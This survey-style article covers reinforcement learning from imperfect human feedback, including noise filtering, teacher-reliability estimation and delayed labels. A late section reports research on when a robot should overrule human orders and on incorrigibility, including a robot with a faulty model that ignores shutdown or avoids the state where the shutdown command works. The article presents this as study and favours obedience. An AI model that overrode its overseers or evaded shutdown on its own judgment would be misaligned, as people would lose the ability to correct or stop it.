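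The researchers tested the method in Mountain Car, dividing the car's positions and speeds into 400 states. They based the simulated teacher's settings on an earlier trial with people, who gave action advice on 47% of steps and were right 95% of the time. Evaluative feedback in the same trial was right only 48% of the time. An agent that always obeyed its stored advice did well for a few episodes, then got worse until it could no longer build up enough momentum to climb the hill. It had stored about 255 instructions, and at a 5% error rate, about 13 would have been wrong. An agent that forgets its advice will probably get a correct instruction when it returns to one of those states and is advised again, but this one kept repeating its mistakes. With probabilistic policy reuse, the agent learned almost immediately.

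Fading does not protect the agent from a poor teacher, however. When the teacher was right 47% of the time and gave advice on 24% of steps, the agent that remembered advice did worse than the one that forgot it. The agent that forgot advice followed wrong advice on about 12% of its steps. Averaged over all states with stored advice, the agent that remembered it initially followed a wrong instruction on about 42% of visits. The teacher never commented on the same state twice, so it could not correct its mistakes.

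The main benefit of memory is that the teacher has far less to do. With the realistic teacher, an agent without memory received an average of 134,590 pieces of advice per experiment, compared with 255 for an agent with memory.

Rules reduced the number of instructions further. In Mountain Car, a teacher can replace 254 instructions with two rules: accelerate right when moving right, and left otherwise. Agents learned as well from the rules as from the instructions. If a rule is wrong, the teacher compares the present state with the one that prompted the rule, names a difference, and adds an exception. But one wrong rule out of two would misdirect the car in about half of all states. Bignold and colleagues did not measure how long people need to think of a rule, so two rules may not be 127 times less work than 254 instructions.

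### Reusing advice in similar states

Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, trained a simulated four-legged robot whose state consists of 105 continuous numbers. An agent that reused advice only in identical states never reused any, because no state repeated. An earlier method groups states into clusters and shares advice within each cluster, but the usual procedure for choosing the number of clusters gave only two for this robot, so advice for one posture could be reused in a very different one.

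Liang and Cruz replaced the clusters with an encoder, a neural network that turns the last 16 states into a short list of numbers. The agent compares this list with those stored alongside earlier advice and selects up to five close matches. If their recommended actions are similar enough, it averages them. In tasks with separate actions, it uses a majority vote instead. Using 16 states rather than one also helps with aliasing, because moments that look the same may have different histories. In one test, the experimenters hid the robot's forward and sideways speed, and the encoder again made early learning faster.

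Liang and Cruz trained the encoder to predict the actions of a network that had already learned the task. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from this extra information. A person who wants to teach a new task would not have such a network.

Looser matching gave the agent more advice to reuse and improved its early results, but later kept it from settling on a good policy. Lowering the teacher's accuracy from 100% to 90% also noticeably harmed learning. The encoder finds similar situations without checking whether the advice was right, so a single mistake can spread to all of them. Requiring the matches to agree filters out isolated errors, but not mistakes the teacher makes consistently.

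*CueLearner* describes a model that generalises corrections, such as "further clockwise", instead of complete instructions. A network learns to predict the correction for any state and action. The agent then applies it repeatedly:

next action = current action + predicted correction

It stops when the corrections become very small or it reaches a set limit. During training, the agent uses this help in every second episode and eventually stops using it, so reward can still correct what it has learned.

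In a simulated navigation task for a four-legged robot, the agent learned from 350 to 500 corrections but needed nearly ten times as many right-or-wrong labels. It needed only 50 to 100 demonstrations, probably because heading straight for the goal usually worked. The researchers also gave 500 corrections themselves in less than 40 minutes and used the resulting policy on a real robot. Their comparisons used simulated teachers and did not vary the error rate, so they do not show how well the method works when some corrections are wrong.

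Even correct feedback can lead to bad predictions when the model applies it too widely. Each correction moves the action further from the examples the model trained on, so errors can build up. The researchers limited this by collecting new feedback on the corrected actions and capping the total change. When they used the model to adapt a trained robot to a very different building, the robot's success rate was 68% without corrections and 65% with changes of up to 60 degrees. Allowing changes of up to 180 degrees lowered the success rate to 61% and raised the collision rate from 4% to 21%. A route planner allowed the same range of changes succeeded 93% of the time, so large changes were necessary, but the model had not learned which ones to make.

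## Late, missing and wrong approval signals in deep networks

An agent that learns from images can't use Advise's method of counting labels for each state, so it needs a network that predicts how the teacher would judge states the teacher never saw. That network has to learn from feedback that arrives late, stops when the person leaves, and is sometimes wrong. DQN-TAMER focuses on late and discontinued feedback, GUIDE on training after the person has gone, and CANDERE-COACH on wrong labels.

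### One network for reward and one for approval

Deep TAMER replaces the original TAMER's model with a neural network, H, that predicts the person's feedback on a scale from −1 ("wrong") to +1 ("right"). Like TAMER, it ignores the environment's reward, so it has nothing new to learn from once the feedback ends.

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, combined Deep TAMER with a DQN. The two networks train separately, one on feedback and the other on reward, and the agent takes the action with the highest value of

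α_q × Q(s, a) + α_h × H(s, a)

This is Knox and Stone's action biasing with deep networks. Both weights start at 1, and the agent multiplies α_h by 0.9999 at every step, so the teacher's influence halves about every 6,900 steps and the agent gradually becomes an ordinary DQN.

Even when the two networks have equal weights, one can influence the agent's choice more than the other. H can differ by 2 between an approved action and a disapproved one. In the 8-by-8 maze of the first experiment, the agent loses 0.01 points per step, so a two-step detour lowers the Q-value by only 0.02, ignoring the discount. Even with perfect Q-values, the agent would follow H on such a choice until α_h fell below 0.01, after about 46,000 steps. In the second experiment, a taxi game, the agent loses a full point per step, so the same detour lowers the Q-value by 2 and the networks have equal influence from the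 start. A mistake in H would therefore do more lasting damage in the maze.

### Labels that arrive late or stop

The simulated teacher approves of moves that bring the agent closer to its target and disapproves of all others. In the tests with delay, its label arrives immediately with a probability of 0.3, one step late with 0.6, and two steps late with 0.1. The teacher also leaves out labels at random, and in some tests it stops giving them altogether after 30 episodes. The agent does not know the true delays and applies each label to its recent moves as if delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely.

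Adding the feedback to the environment's reward helped an ordinary DQN only when the feedback wasn't delayed. DQN-TAMER learned faster than a DQN without feedback even when there was a delay. Spreading each label over three moves probably explains little of the difference between these two ways of using feedback. It puts a third of the label's weight on the intended move, while an agent that ignores the delay credits the intended move 30% of the time. Keeping feedback out of the Q-values probably matters more, because a misplaced bonus there spreads to earlier moves.

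When feedback stopped after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from reward. DQN-TAMER did best in both games, including a version of the maze in which the agent saw only the eight squares around it. Arakawa and colleagues averaged 30 runs but published only learning curves for these comparisons. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes the improvement as slight and questions whether the simulated teacher resembles people, who tend to praise too much and change their standards.

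The teacher also ignores walls when it counts the squares to the goal, so it always marks the right move as wrong where the route around a wall leads away from the goal. Deep TAMER has no reward to correct this, which may be one reason it did badly.

In one demonstration, the researchers used a camera to read the facial expressions of a person watching a small robot car in a maze. A happy face counted as +1, and an angry, sad or fearful one as −1. The software got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, but the car still learned the route. These errors may not have been random, since someone who frowns in concentration at difficult corners would seem to disapprove each time.

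### A model that replaces the person

In DQN-TAMER, the teacher's influence fades, but a model of the teacher can keep giving feedback after the teacher leaves. The model may be wrong about images unlike any the teacher judged, yet it still produces an answer for them. *FRESH* (Xiao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by training a network with several outputs on different samples of the feedback. The agent receives a bonus for taking the action the network predicts is best, but only if the outputs largely agree. In the Atari game Bowling, the agent scored about 180 points on average, compared with about 150 for a human expert. The teacher judged recordings, so reaction time was not a problem.

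In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) collected live feedback from 50 adults with no training in the method. Each person watched an agent for 10 minutes and rated its behaviour continuously, from bad to good, by moving a mouse over a window. The program added the rating to the environment's reward. Meanwhile, a network learned to predict the ratings, and its predictions replaced them for another 10 minutes after the person stopped.

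The researchers handled delay by shifting every rating back by a fixed time, two seconds in a bowling game and one second in two maze games. They chose these values by trying the system themselves. Deep TAMER instead spread each rating over everything the agent had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. A fixed shift is simpler, but it suits some people better than others. In hide-and-seek, one of the maze games, participants with faster reflexes trained better agents.

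In the maze games, the agent had to find a treasure or catch an opponent. Its success rate was up to 30% higher than the same learner's without a teacher, and it reached the same level in half the time. Averaged over all 50 people, its success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher than an improved Deep TAMER's. In bowling, all methods did about equally well. Zhang, Ji and colleagues checked the model of the teacher by looking at its predictions for new behaviour. This check does not show how much of the progress in the second 10 minutes came from the model and how much from further training on the game's own reward.

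GUIDE is a form of reward shaping and has some of its weaknesses. The maze games subtract one point per step and human ratings run from −1 to 1, so constant full approval would cancel the penalty for being slow.

The model also assumes that a person always gives the same rating to the same behaviour. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined the ratings from the 50 participants and found that people often rated nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. They suggest that people reward an agent for exploring at first but later expect results. A model trained on all the ratings averages these standards.

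Their alternative compares ratings only within five-second windows, during which a person's standards should hardly change. Each window contains 10 ratings, giving 45 pairs. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, the program counts them as equal. With feedback from the 15 participants who scored highest on cognitive tests, this method did better than GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 participants, it did slightly worse in the treasure game. Combining the 50 people's models by vote gave the best results, though few projects have 50 teachers for one task. In the two maze games, the combined model even beat a reward that experts had designed.

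### Why praise fades

MacGlashan and colleagues had already shown that people judge an action relative to what the learner usually does. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. The dog followed a script in which it behaved badly, tolerably or well in the first two rounds, depending on the group. In the third round, every group saw the same tolerable route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary.

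On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of this route an average of +9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had behaved tolerably, and −10.8 if it had behaved well. The last two averages differed significantly from the first but not from each other. People therefore judged the same step by whether it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour.

The researchers describe such feedback with the advantage function:

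A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average value of the actions in a state, weighted by how often the agent takes each one. Suppose the right action is worth 10 and the wrong one 2. If the agent chooses correctly a quarter of the time, the average is 4, so the right action receives praise of +6. If it chooses correctly 90% of the time, the average is 9.2 and the same action receives only +0.8. If it always chooses correctly, the action receives no praise, even though the teacher's opinion of it has not changed.

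COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm by MacGlashan and colleagues, makes an action more likely after praise and less likely after criticism. It changes nothing when there is no feedback, so the agent keeps a learned behaviour after the praise stops. A TAMER agent treats each rating as a fixed measure of the action's quality, so fading praise lowers its estimate of a good action. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a robot task in which this can make the agent unlearn the behaviour.

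Delay is a particular problem for the robot trained with COACH, because it makes a decision every 33 milliseconds. People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, during which the robot makes 6 to 24 decisions. COACH therefore applies feedback to the decision made a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a record in which older decisions count for less, so that praise also reinforces the moves leading up to a success.

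### Filtering out wrong labels

Deep COACH applies this method with a neural network. The agent receives no reward from the environment, so it has no other evidence to correct a wrong label. In *CANDERE-COACH*, Li, Das and Taylor (2024) tested the effect of wrong labels by randomly flipping up to 40% of a simulated teacher's labels. With unlimited feedback, Deep COACH still learned to balance a pole on a cart with 40% of labels flipped, because correct labels outnumbered wrong ones. With only 1,000 labels, its performance got worse as training went on.

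Their remedy is a second network, a classifier that estimates how likely an action is to deserve a "right". Before each update, the program filters a batch of stored labels:

1. It calculates the classifier's loss for each label. If the classifier gave the label a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If it gave the label 0.1, the loss is 2.3.
2. It keeps the labels with the lowest losses. At a 30% error rate, it keeps 70% of the batch.
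3. It flips some of the labels with the highest losses, on the assumption that they are wrong.
4. It trains both the agent and the classifier on the kept and flipped labels.

The method relies on neural networks' tendency to learn regular patterns before exceptions. With 30% of labels wrong (a C of 0.7), the agent learned all three test tasks: balancing a pole, using a key to open a door, and landing a spacecraft. With 40% wrong, it did better than Deep COACH on all three, but it was unstable at balancing the pole and did not reach the 200 points that count as a successful landing.

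The program must know the error rate in advance, and the classifier needs some correct labels first. About 20 were enough for the pole task at a 30% error rate, while the landing task used 150. When these first labels also contained errors, the method still worked at error rates of 10% and 20% but began to fail at 30%. The classifier also had to keep learning, because one frozen after the initial training became less accurate as the agent reached new states. In one test with 30% of labels wrong, a classifier that kept learning raised the share of correct labels after filtering to about 95%.

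Although the method builds on COACH, it assumes that each action in each state has one correct label. Its simulated teacher approves only of the best action, however well the agent is doing. A real person might praise a tolerable route early on and criticise it later. The filter could then wrongly classify the criticism as an error and change it to praise.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Randomly flipped labels are relatively easy to filter out. If a teacher is wrong 10% of the time at random, most labels at any junction are correct, so the classifier learns the correct answer and the occasional wrong label produces a high loss. But if the teacher always misjudges one junction, the labels there are consistent, and the classifier can learn the mistake. Those labels then have a low loss and pass the filter. Because the filter keeps only a fixed share of each batch, it discards correct labels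 from elsewhere instead.

GUIDE's model of the teacher would also learn such a mistake and repeat it after the person left. DQN-TAMER is better protected against this because the weight on the teacher's feedback fades and the agent can learn from reward that the advice was wrong.

Li, Das and Taylor left systematic errors to later research. Li and Das returned to the problem with Kethireddy in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tested RIME, a filter that works on the same principle but uses comparisons between two clips of behaviour. RIME trusts comparisons that agree with its current model of the reward and flips some that strongly disagree. The researchers used several methods to choose which comparisons to corrupt. The table gives the average final score over five runs for three simulated robots, with 10% and 30% of comparisons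 wrong.

| Where the errors occur | Walker, 10% | Walker, 30% | HalfCheetah, 10% | HalfCheetah, 30% | Quadruped, 10% | Quadruped, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 848 | 363 | 652 | 473 | 575 | 313 |
| Clips that differ in the force on the joints | 905 | 625 | 642 | 440 | 568 | 216 |
| Clips the reward model rates almost equally | 918 | 498 | 550 | 182 | 460 | 195 |
| Clips that look alike and get similar ratings | 762 | 369 | 562 | 295 | 326 | 156 |

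The filter often fails against non-random errors, but not on every task. The study covers eight kinds, including one designed to evade the filter, at four error rates. They led to lower scores than random errors in 30 of 32 comparisons for HalfCheetah and 24 of 32 for Quadruped, but in only 11 of 32 for Walker. Scores varied widely between runs, so the individual differences are uncertain.

The researchers also compared RIME with three methods without a filter. RIME did not come first in 94% of cases for HalfCheetah, 63% for Walker and 56% for Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah result counts clearly against the filter, though the researchers take the results together as evidence that methods without a filter can do better.

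Some systematic errors do less harm than random ones. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes a teacher who errs mainly on close comparisons from one who errs on easy and hard comparisons alike. Choosing the worse of two almost equally good clips does the agent little harm. Li, Kethireddy and Das used a small vision-language model as the teacher for the pole task. It got 46% of its answers wrong, mostly on similar images, but the agent still learned. With the same share of random errors, the agent failed completely. In a harder football task, agents failed with both kinds of error.

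A short-sighted teacher, who judges a clip mainly by its final moments, also makes systematic errors. *STAIR* (2025), a method that compares clips from the same stage of a task, did better than the methods it was compared with when some of the answers came from such a teacher. The other answers came from a teacher who was randomly wrong 20% of the time, so the test does not isolate the effect of short-sightedness. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the short-sighted teacher to label single clips "good" or "bad", which is closer to the feedback CANDERE-COACH uses.

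Another approach corrects for errors on average without trying to identify them. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained agents to operate desktop software, with an AI model judging from the final screenshot whether the task was complete. The judge accepted failures and rejected successes at different rates, so they adjusted its verdict, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

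corrected reward = (verdict − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

If the judge accepts 20% of failures and rejects 10% of successes, a verdict of success counts as 1.14 and one of failure as −0.29. These values average to 1 for real successes and 0 for real failures. This correction raised success rates by an average of 5.1 percentage points over training on the raw verdicts. But it uses one pair of error rates for each operating system, so if the judge always misreads one application, the agent will still receive rewards for failing there.

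In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) allow an adversary to flip the answers to any comparisons, up to a fixed number. They give less weight to comparisons involving behaviour the agent knows little about. They prove a limit on the agent's total loss compared with the best policy, and the part of this limit due to wrong answers grows in proportion to their number. The guarantee is useful if a teacher makes a limited number of mistakes. But if a teacher is wrong about the same situation in a tenth of all episodes, mistakes keep accumulating during training, and the proof no longer guarantees that the agent will approach the best policy.

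## Estimating how reliable each teacher is

Like CANDERE-COACH, Advise requires the user to set in advance how often the teacher is right (C), which nobody knows for a real person. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) extends Advise so that the agent estimates C separately for each of several teachers while it learns.

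### Guessing the best action, then C

To count a teacher's mistakes, the agent must know which actions are right, but it wants the teacher's help because it doesn't know this. Yamagata and colleagues use a standard statistical method for such problems, expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

1. Using the current estimate of C, calculate the probability P that the labelled action is the best one in its state. This is the Advise product of what the labels suggest and what the agent has learned from reward.
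2. Re-estimate C. A "right" label is correct with probability P, and a "wrong" label is correct with probability 1 − P, so

C = [P × (number of "right" labels) + (1 − P) × (number of "wrong" labels)] / (total number of labels)

Suppose a junction has two exits, and the agent estimates from its own experience that east is the better one with probability 0.7. A teacher has labelled east "right" four times and "wrong" once. The estimate of C starts at 0.5, where labels carry no information, so P is the agent's own 0.7. The new estimate of C is (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1) / 5 = 0.62.

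In the second round, the labels start to affect P. The odds in favour of east are 0.7 × 0.62³ to 0.3 × 0.38³, or about 10 to 1, so P rises to 0.91 and C to 0.75. After a few more rounds, C settles at about 0.8, because the agent is almost sure that east is right, and in that case four of the five labels are correct.

### Averaging over states and combining teachers

A handful of labels in one state gives only a rough estimate, so the agent keeps a running average for each teacher:

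new C = old C + α × (estimate from this state − old C)

The step size α depends on how much evidence supports the old average and the new estimate. The new estimate's weight is the number of labels in the state multiplied by the sum of the absolute Q-values in that state. If the old average is 0.6 with a weight of 300, and a new estimate of 0.8 has a weight of 100, then α is 100/400 and the average rises to 0.65. The old weight shrinks by 2% at each update, so the average can adapt if the teacher's reliability changes.

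The formula uses Q-values as weights because they start at zero, so large values suggest that the agent has some experience of the state. Without this weighting, an untrained agent could badly misjudge its teachers. At a junction with four exits, it would give each exit a probability of 0.25, and the same five labels for east would produce a first estimate of 0.35, falling to about 0.2 in later rounds. Because the Q-values are zero, this estimate gets no weight.

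The weighting has a drawback when a task's only reward is far away. Every Q-value stays at zero until the agent first reaches the reward. Until then, C stays at 0.5 for every teacher, and the agent ignores them all when their help would be most useful.

To combine feedback from several teachers, the agent multiplies their probabilities. At a junction with two exits, a teacher's "right" for east multiplies the odds that east is correct by C / (1 − C). If teachers with C at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 all call east "right", the odds change by a factor of 9 × 1.5 × 0.25, or about 3.4. This calculation assumes that the teachers make independent mistakes, so if three teachers misread the map in the same way, the agent still counts their feedback as three separate pieces of evidence.

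### Eight teachers in Pac-Man

Yamagata and colleagues tested the method on the five-by-five Pac-Man board with eight simulated teachers, whose C values were spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9. Each teacher labelled 20% of the moves. The agent learned faster than one without teachers and one that assumed a C of 0.8 for every teacher. Averaged over 200 runs, all eight estimates converged on the true values.

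An agent that assumes a C of 0.8 for every teacher loses most of the information in such a group. If each teacher labels a good move once, the agent receives on average 4.4 "right" labels and 3.6 "wrong" ones, a net of 0.8 "right" labels. An agent that knows each teacher's C gets as much evidence from the same eight labels as it would from about three net "right" labels by a teacher with a C of 0.8.

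In tests with a single teacher, assuming a C of 0.8 severely harmed learning when the true value was far from 0.8. Griffith and colleagues found wrong estimates less damaging, but their estimates were all above 0.5, as was the teacher's true C. So their agent gave good labels too much or too little weight but never took them to mean the opposite. An agent that assumes a C of 0.8 when the true value is 0.2 learns to prefer the actions it should avoid.

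### A teacher who is usually wrong

When the agent estimated each teacher's reliability, C, a teacher who was correct 20% of the time helped almost exactly as much as one who was correct 80%. A "right" from the first teacher and a "wrong" from the second both multiply an action's odds by 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, so the agent in effect reverses the first teacher's labels.

This symmetry holds only when there are two possible answers. If a teacher names one of four actions and is right 20% of the time, reversing the advice means avoiding the named action. If the errors are spread evenly, each of the three remaining actions is right 27% of the time, so the agent has learned almost nothing.

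An agent that can't reverse bad advice needs better teachers. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) trained agents that always followed the advice they received, in a grid where the goal moved every ten episodes. When a teacher was wrong, it recommended the worst possible action. The agents did no better than agents without a teacher when the teachers' accuracy or availability fell below about 60%.

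### A starting assumption about each teacher

Erskine and colleagues replaced the single estimate of C with a probability distribution, which shows how uncertain the estimate is. Their method, variational inference, alternates between the same two steps. It starts as if each teacher had already given 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, then adds the expected numbers of correct and wrong labels from all states.

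At the two-exit junction, the first round adds 3.1 correct labels and 1.9 wrong ones, so the average estimate of C barely moves, from 0.90 to 0.89. A few misleading labels therefore can't lower the estimate much. But if a teacher's true C is 0.3, the estimate takes about 200 labels to fall to 0.5, even if the agent knows all the right answers.

In Pac-Man, agents that estimated C did well whether its true value was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, but the best result came from an agent with C fixed at 0.8 and a teacher whose true C was also 0.8. An experimenter who already knows a teacher's error rate should therefore use it to set C instead of having the agent estimate it.

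### Asking about uncertain moves

Erskine and colleagues also tried to get more from each label. After an episode, their agent asks for labels only on the moves where it is least sure whether the action was the best one. It measures this with entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is highest when the probability of "yes" is 0.5. But in a state with four actions, an agent that knows nothing gives each action a probability of 0.25. The method therefore first rescales the probability p, where N is the number of actions:

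p′ = p / (p + (1 − p) / (N − 1))

With four actions, a p of 0.25 becomes 0.5, which has the maximum entropy of 1 bit. A p of 0.5 becomes 0.75, which has an entropy of 0.81 bits.

The table compares this method with asking about random moves. For the games, it gives the area under the learning curve, which is larger when the agent learns faster. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross a grid without falling into holes. For blood glucose, the table gives the percentage of training time that a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes spent in the healthy range.

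| Task | No teacher | Random moves | Uncertain moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 547 | 632 | 661 |
| Taxi | 201 | 209 | 210 |
| Frozen Lake, several routes | 0.0 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| Frozen Lake, easy | 0.2 | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| Frozen Lake, medium | 0.0 | 31.4 | 35.1 |
| Frozen Lake, hard | 0.0 | 19.1 | 26.4 |
| Blood glucose, child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Blood glucose, adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
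| Blood glucose, adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Four simulated teachers, with C values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, labelled the games. On the Frozen Lake maps, agents without a teacher made almost no progress. Assuming that teachers are reliable probably mattered here, because it lets the agent follow them before it has found any reward.

Choosing uncertain moves made almost no difference in Taxi or on the easy lake, but raised the score on the hardest lake by 38%. Erskine and colleagues suggest that in open environments, several actions are often about equally good, so the agent is uncertain which is best but its choice hardly matters. On the harder maps, it has to pass through narrow gaps where one wrong move matters a lot. In Taxi there was also little to gain, because even random feedback improved the score by only 4%.

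The blood-glucose agents chose from six insulin doses, with feedback from five simulated teachers whose C ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. Choosing uncertain moves helped all three virtual patients, and the differences were larger than the variation between each patient's five runs. The method still needs a table of states, so the researchers divided glucose, meals, active insulin and time of day into a few ranges each. They leave deep Q-networks and human teachers to later research.

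### Advisers who state their own uncertainty

The agent can take a teacher's reliability as an input instead of inferring it. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, an adviser rates places on a map from −2 to +2 before training, and each rating has an uncertainty u between 0 and 1. The adviser can set u directly, or the program can calculate it, for example by assuming that people know less about places further away.

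The method uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, adding up to 1. Suppose the adviser gives a neighbouring square the top rating with u at 0.5. The belief that moving there is good is then 0.5, the disbelief is 0 and the uncertainty is 0.5. The untrained agent gives the move a probability of 0.25, which counts as a belief of 0.25 and a disbelief of 0.75. The fusion rule discards the part where the two contradict each other, 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and rescales the rest:

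fused belief = (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.4

After the program rescales the probabilities of all four actions to add up to 1, the probability of the move is about 0.35. It would be 0.28 if u were 0.8, and 0.57 if u were 0. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier account of the method, notes that people don't find subjective logic intuitive and recommends giving them a simple language for their advice.

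The researchers tested the method on a 12-by-12 Frozen Lake. In 10,000 attempts, an agent without advice reached the goal about 700 times. An agent given one person's ratings for 10% of the squares succeeded 9,768 times at u = 0, 6,121 times at u = 0.4 and 1,126 times at u = 0.8. At u = 0.6 and above, the differences from the agent without advice were not statistically significant.

These results show what happens when an agent discounts good advice, but not how it copes with bad advice. The adviser was one of the researchers and knew the whole map, and the experimenters changed u without making the advice less accurate. Stated uncertainty is useful only if people know when they are likely to be wrong. If an adviser is certain that a good square is bad, the formula reduces the probability of moving there to zero.

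### When the agent misjudges a good teacher

One advantage of stated uncertainty is that, unlike estimates of C, it does not depend on the agent's opinion. Suppose the agent at the two-exit junction has come to favour north by mistake and gives east a probability of only 0.3. The teacher has again labelled east "right" four times and "wrong" once. The first round now puts C at (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1) / 5 = 0.38, and later rounds lower it to about 0.2. The agent therefore treats a good teacher as usually wrong, reverses the labels and goes north more than 99% of the time. The arbiter's consensus check makes an agent listen less to a teacher who keeps correcting it, but here the corrections strengthen its mistaken preference for north.

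The agent's own probabilities can make this more likely. Yamagata and colleagues calculate them from the gaps between Q-values. With their settings, a gap of 10 points, the value of one food pellet, makes one action nearly 800 times as likely as the other, even if the agent has tried each only once. The weighting offers limited protection because a large Q-value can still be wrong.

In Pac-Man, the estimates still converged on the true values. The game's rewards do not depend on the teachers, so an agent that reverses good advice gets caught by the ghost and corrects its Q-values. The starting assumption of Erskine and colleagues also helps. If the agent that favours north starts as though it had already received 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, it keeps its estimate of C near 0.9 and goes east about 99% of the time.

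Without rewards from the environment, nothing corrects the agent. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with teachers who compare pairs of behaviours. Its method learns a reward model and a trust score for each teacher, from −1 (reverse the answers) through 0 (ignore them) to 1 (believe them). Flipping the signs of the reward model and all the trust scores together fits the answers equally well, so the data cannot show which version is right.

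The method starts by trusting every teacher and using a reward model that rates everything equally, so the majority of teachers determines what it learns. It found the right reward in all 200 runs with three reliable teachers and one who systematically preferred the worse behaviour, but in none with one reliable teacher and three bad ones. When the reward model started with large random values instead, the method found the right reward in only 36% of runs with three reliable teachers, because the arbitrary first model determined who seemed reliable. Hosseini and colleagues also warn that a teacher who disagrees with the rest may simply have different values, and the method would reverse that person's answers.

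Judging teachers by results can lead to a similar trap. In a second experiment by Mesto and Cruz, an agent chose among five teachers according to the total reward it associated with each. It picked the same one 93% of the time, although that teacher had learned with the smallest reward for reaching the goal. Mesto and Cruz attribute this to the teacher's small penalty for each step. But the agent rarely chose another teacher that had an even smaller penalty and twice the goal reward. Their other explanation, a feedback loop, is more convincing. The rule adds up rewards instead of averaging them, so if a teacher gets ahead early, the agent chooses it more often and its lead grows.

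*Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that this danger is general. An agent can settle on a confident but wrong view if it can't observe how reliable its feedback is and its beliefs affect what it experiences next. The paper proposes watching for erratic changes in the agent's policy and giving less weight to the feedback that causes them. In a test with corrupted rewards, the agent's trust fell during the corruption and recovered afterwards. A teacher who is consistently wrong may not cause erratic policy changes.

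### When to overrule a person

An agent that can distrust a teacher can also disobey their orders, and Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analysed when this benefits the person in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. In each round of their model, a person orders a robot to take an action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The person knows what makes an outcome good, while the robot has to infer it from the orders. The person usually orders good actions but sometimes makes mistakes, mostly when the options have similar value.

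Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with a correct model does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person is not perfectly rational. The robot can learn more about what someone wants from many orders than from the latest one alone. If a passenger has always chosen the quickest route and now asks for a slower one with no apparent benefit, the request is probably a slip. The more mistakes a person makes, the more the robot eventually gains by overruling them, but the longer it takes to learn their preferences.

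The result reverses when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. If the passenger also wants to avoid noisy roads, but the robot considers only time and fuel, it will treat sensible detours as mistakes. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Irrelevant features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than necessary at first, but it still learned to do as well as possible.

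A wrong estimate of how often the person makes mistakes did not harm robots that chose the preferences most likely to have produced the person's orders, because changing the estimate makes all the inferred preferences stronger or weaker without changing their ranking. In Advise, a wrong C does matter, because C determines how much weight the agent gives the labels relative to what it has learned from reward.

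Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first few orders, ten in their simulations, and checks whether it can explain each one separately. A robot with the right features nearly always can, because almost any single order makes sense under some set of preferences. If the robot often cannot, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. The test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen those of the others. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

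*The Veto Variable* (2026) identifies the same weak points in the related argument that a robot unsure of its goal has a reason to let people switch it off. The argument fails if the robot is overconfident or the person's decisions are too irrational to be informative. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, re-examines this argument in a modified version of Milli and colleagues' set-up and shows how much harm a wrong model can do. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 point, while a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programming error makes the robot see the −50 as +54.

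A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the person says, because it estimates that the action is worth at least 2 points in either case. In 5% of games the action loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5 points per game. The other games earn at most 2 points each, so the average result is negative however well the person gives orders. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot can disobey it. If the programmers make the robot obey that one command unconditionally, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown, which earns 0.9 points on average. But the protection fails if the robot finds a way to avoid the state in which the command works.

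## Asking for advice only when it is worth its cost

The arbiter may ask for advice on nearly half of its steps, which no person would tolerate for long. Questions take up the teacher's time, and in some tasks they also use up one of the agent's turns. To ask only when an answer is likely to improve its decision, an agent needs to estimate what it has not yet learned, how good the teacher is, or both.

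### A limited advice budget

In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) let a trained agent advise a beginner a fixed number of times. The budget was 1,000 pieces of advice in Pac-Man, about half the number of steps in a well-played game, and 100 in Mountain Car.

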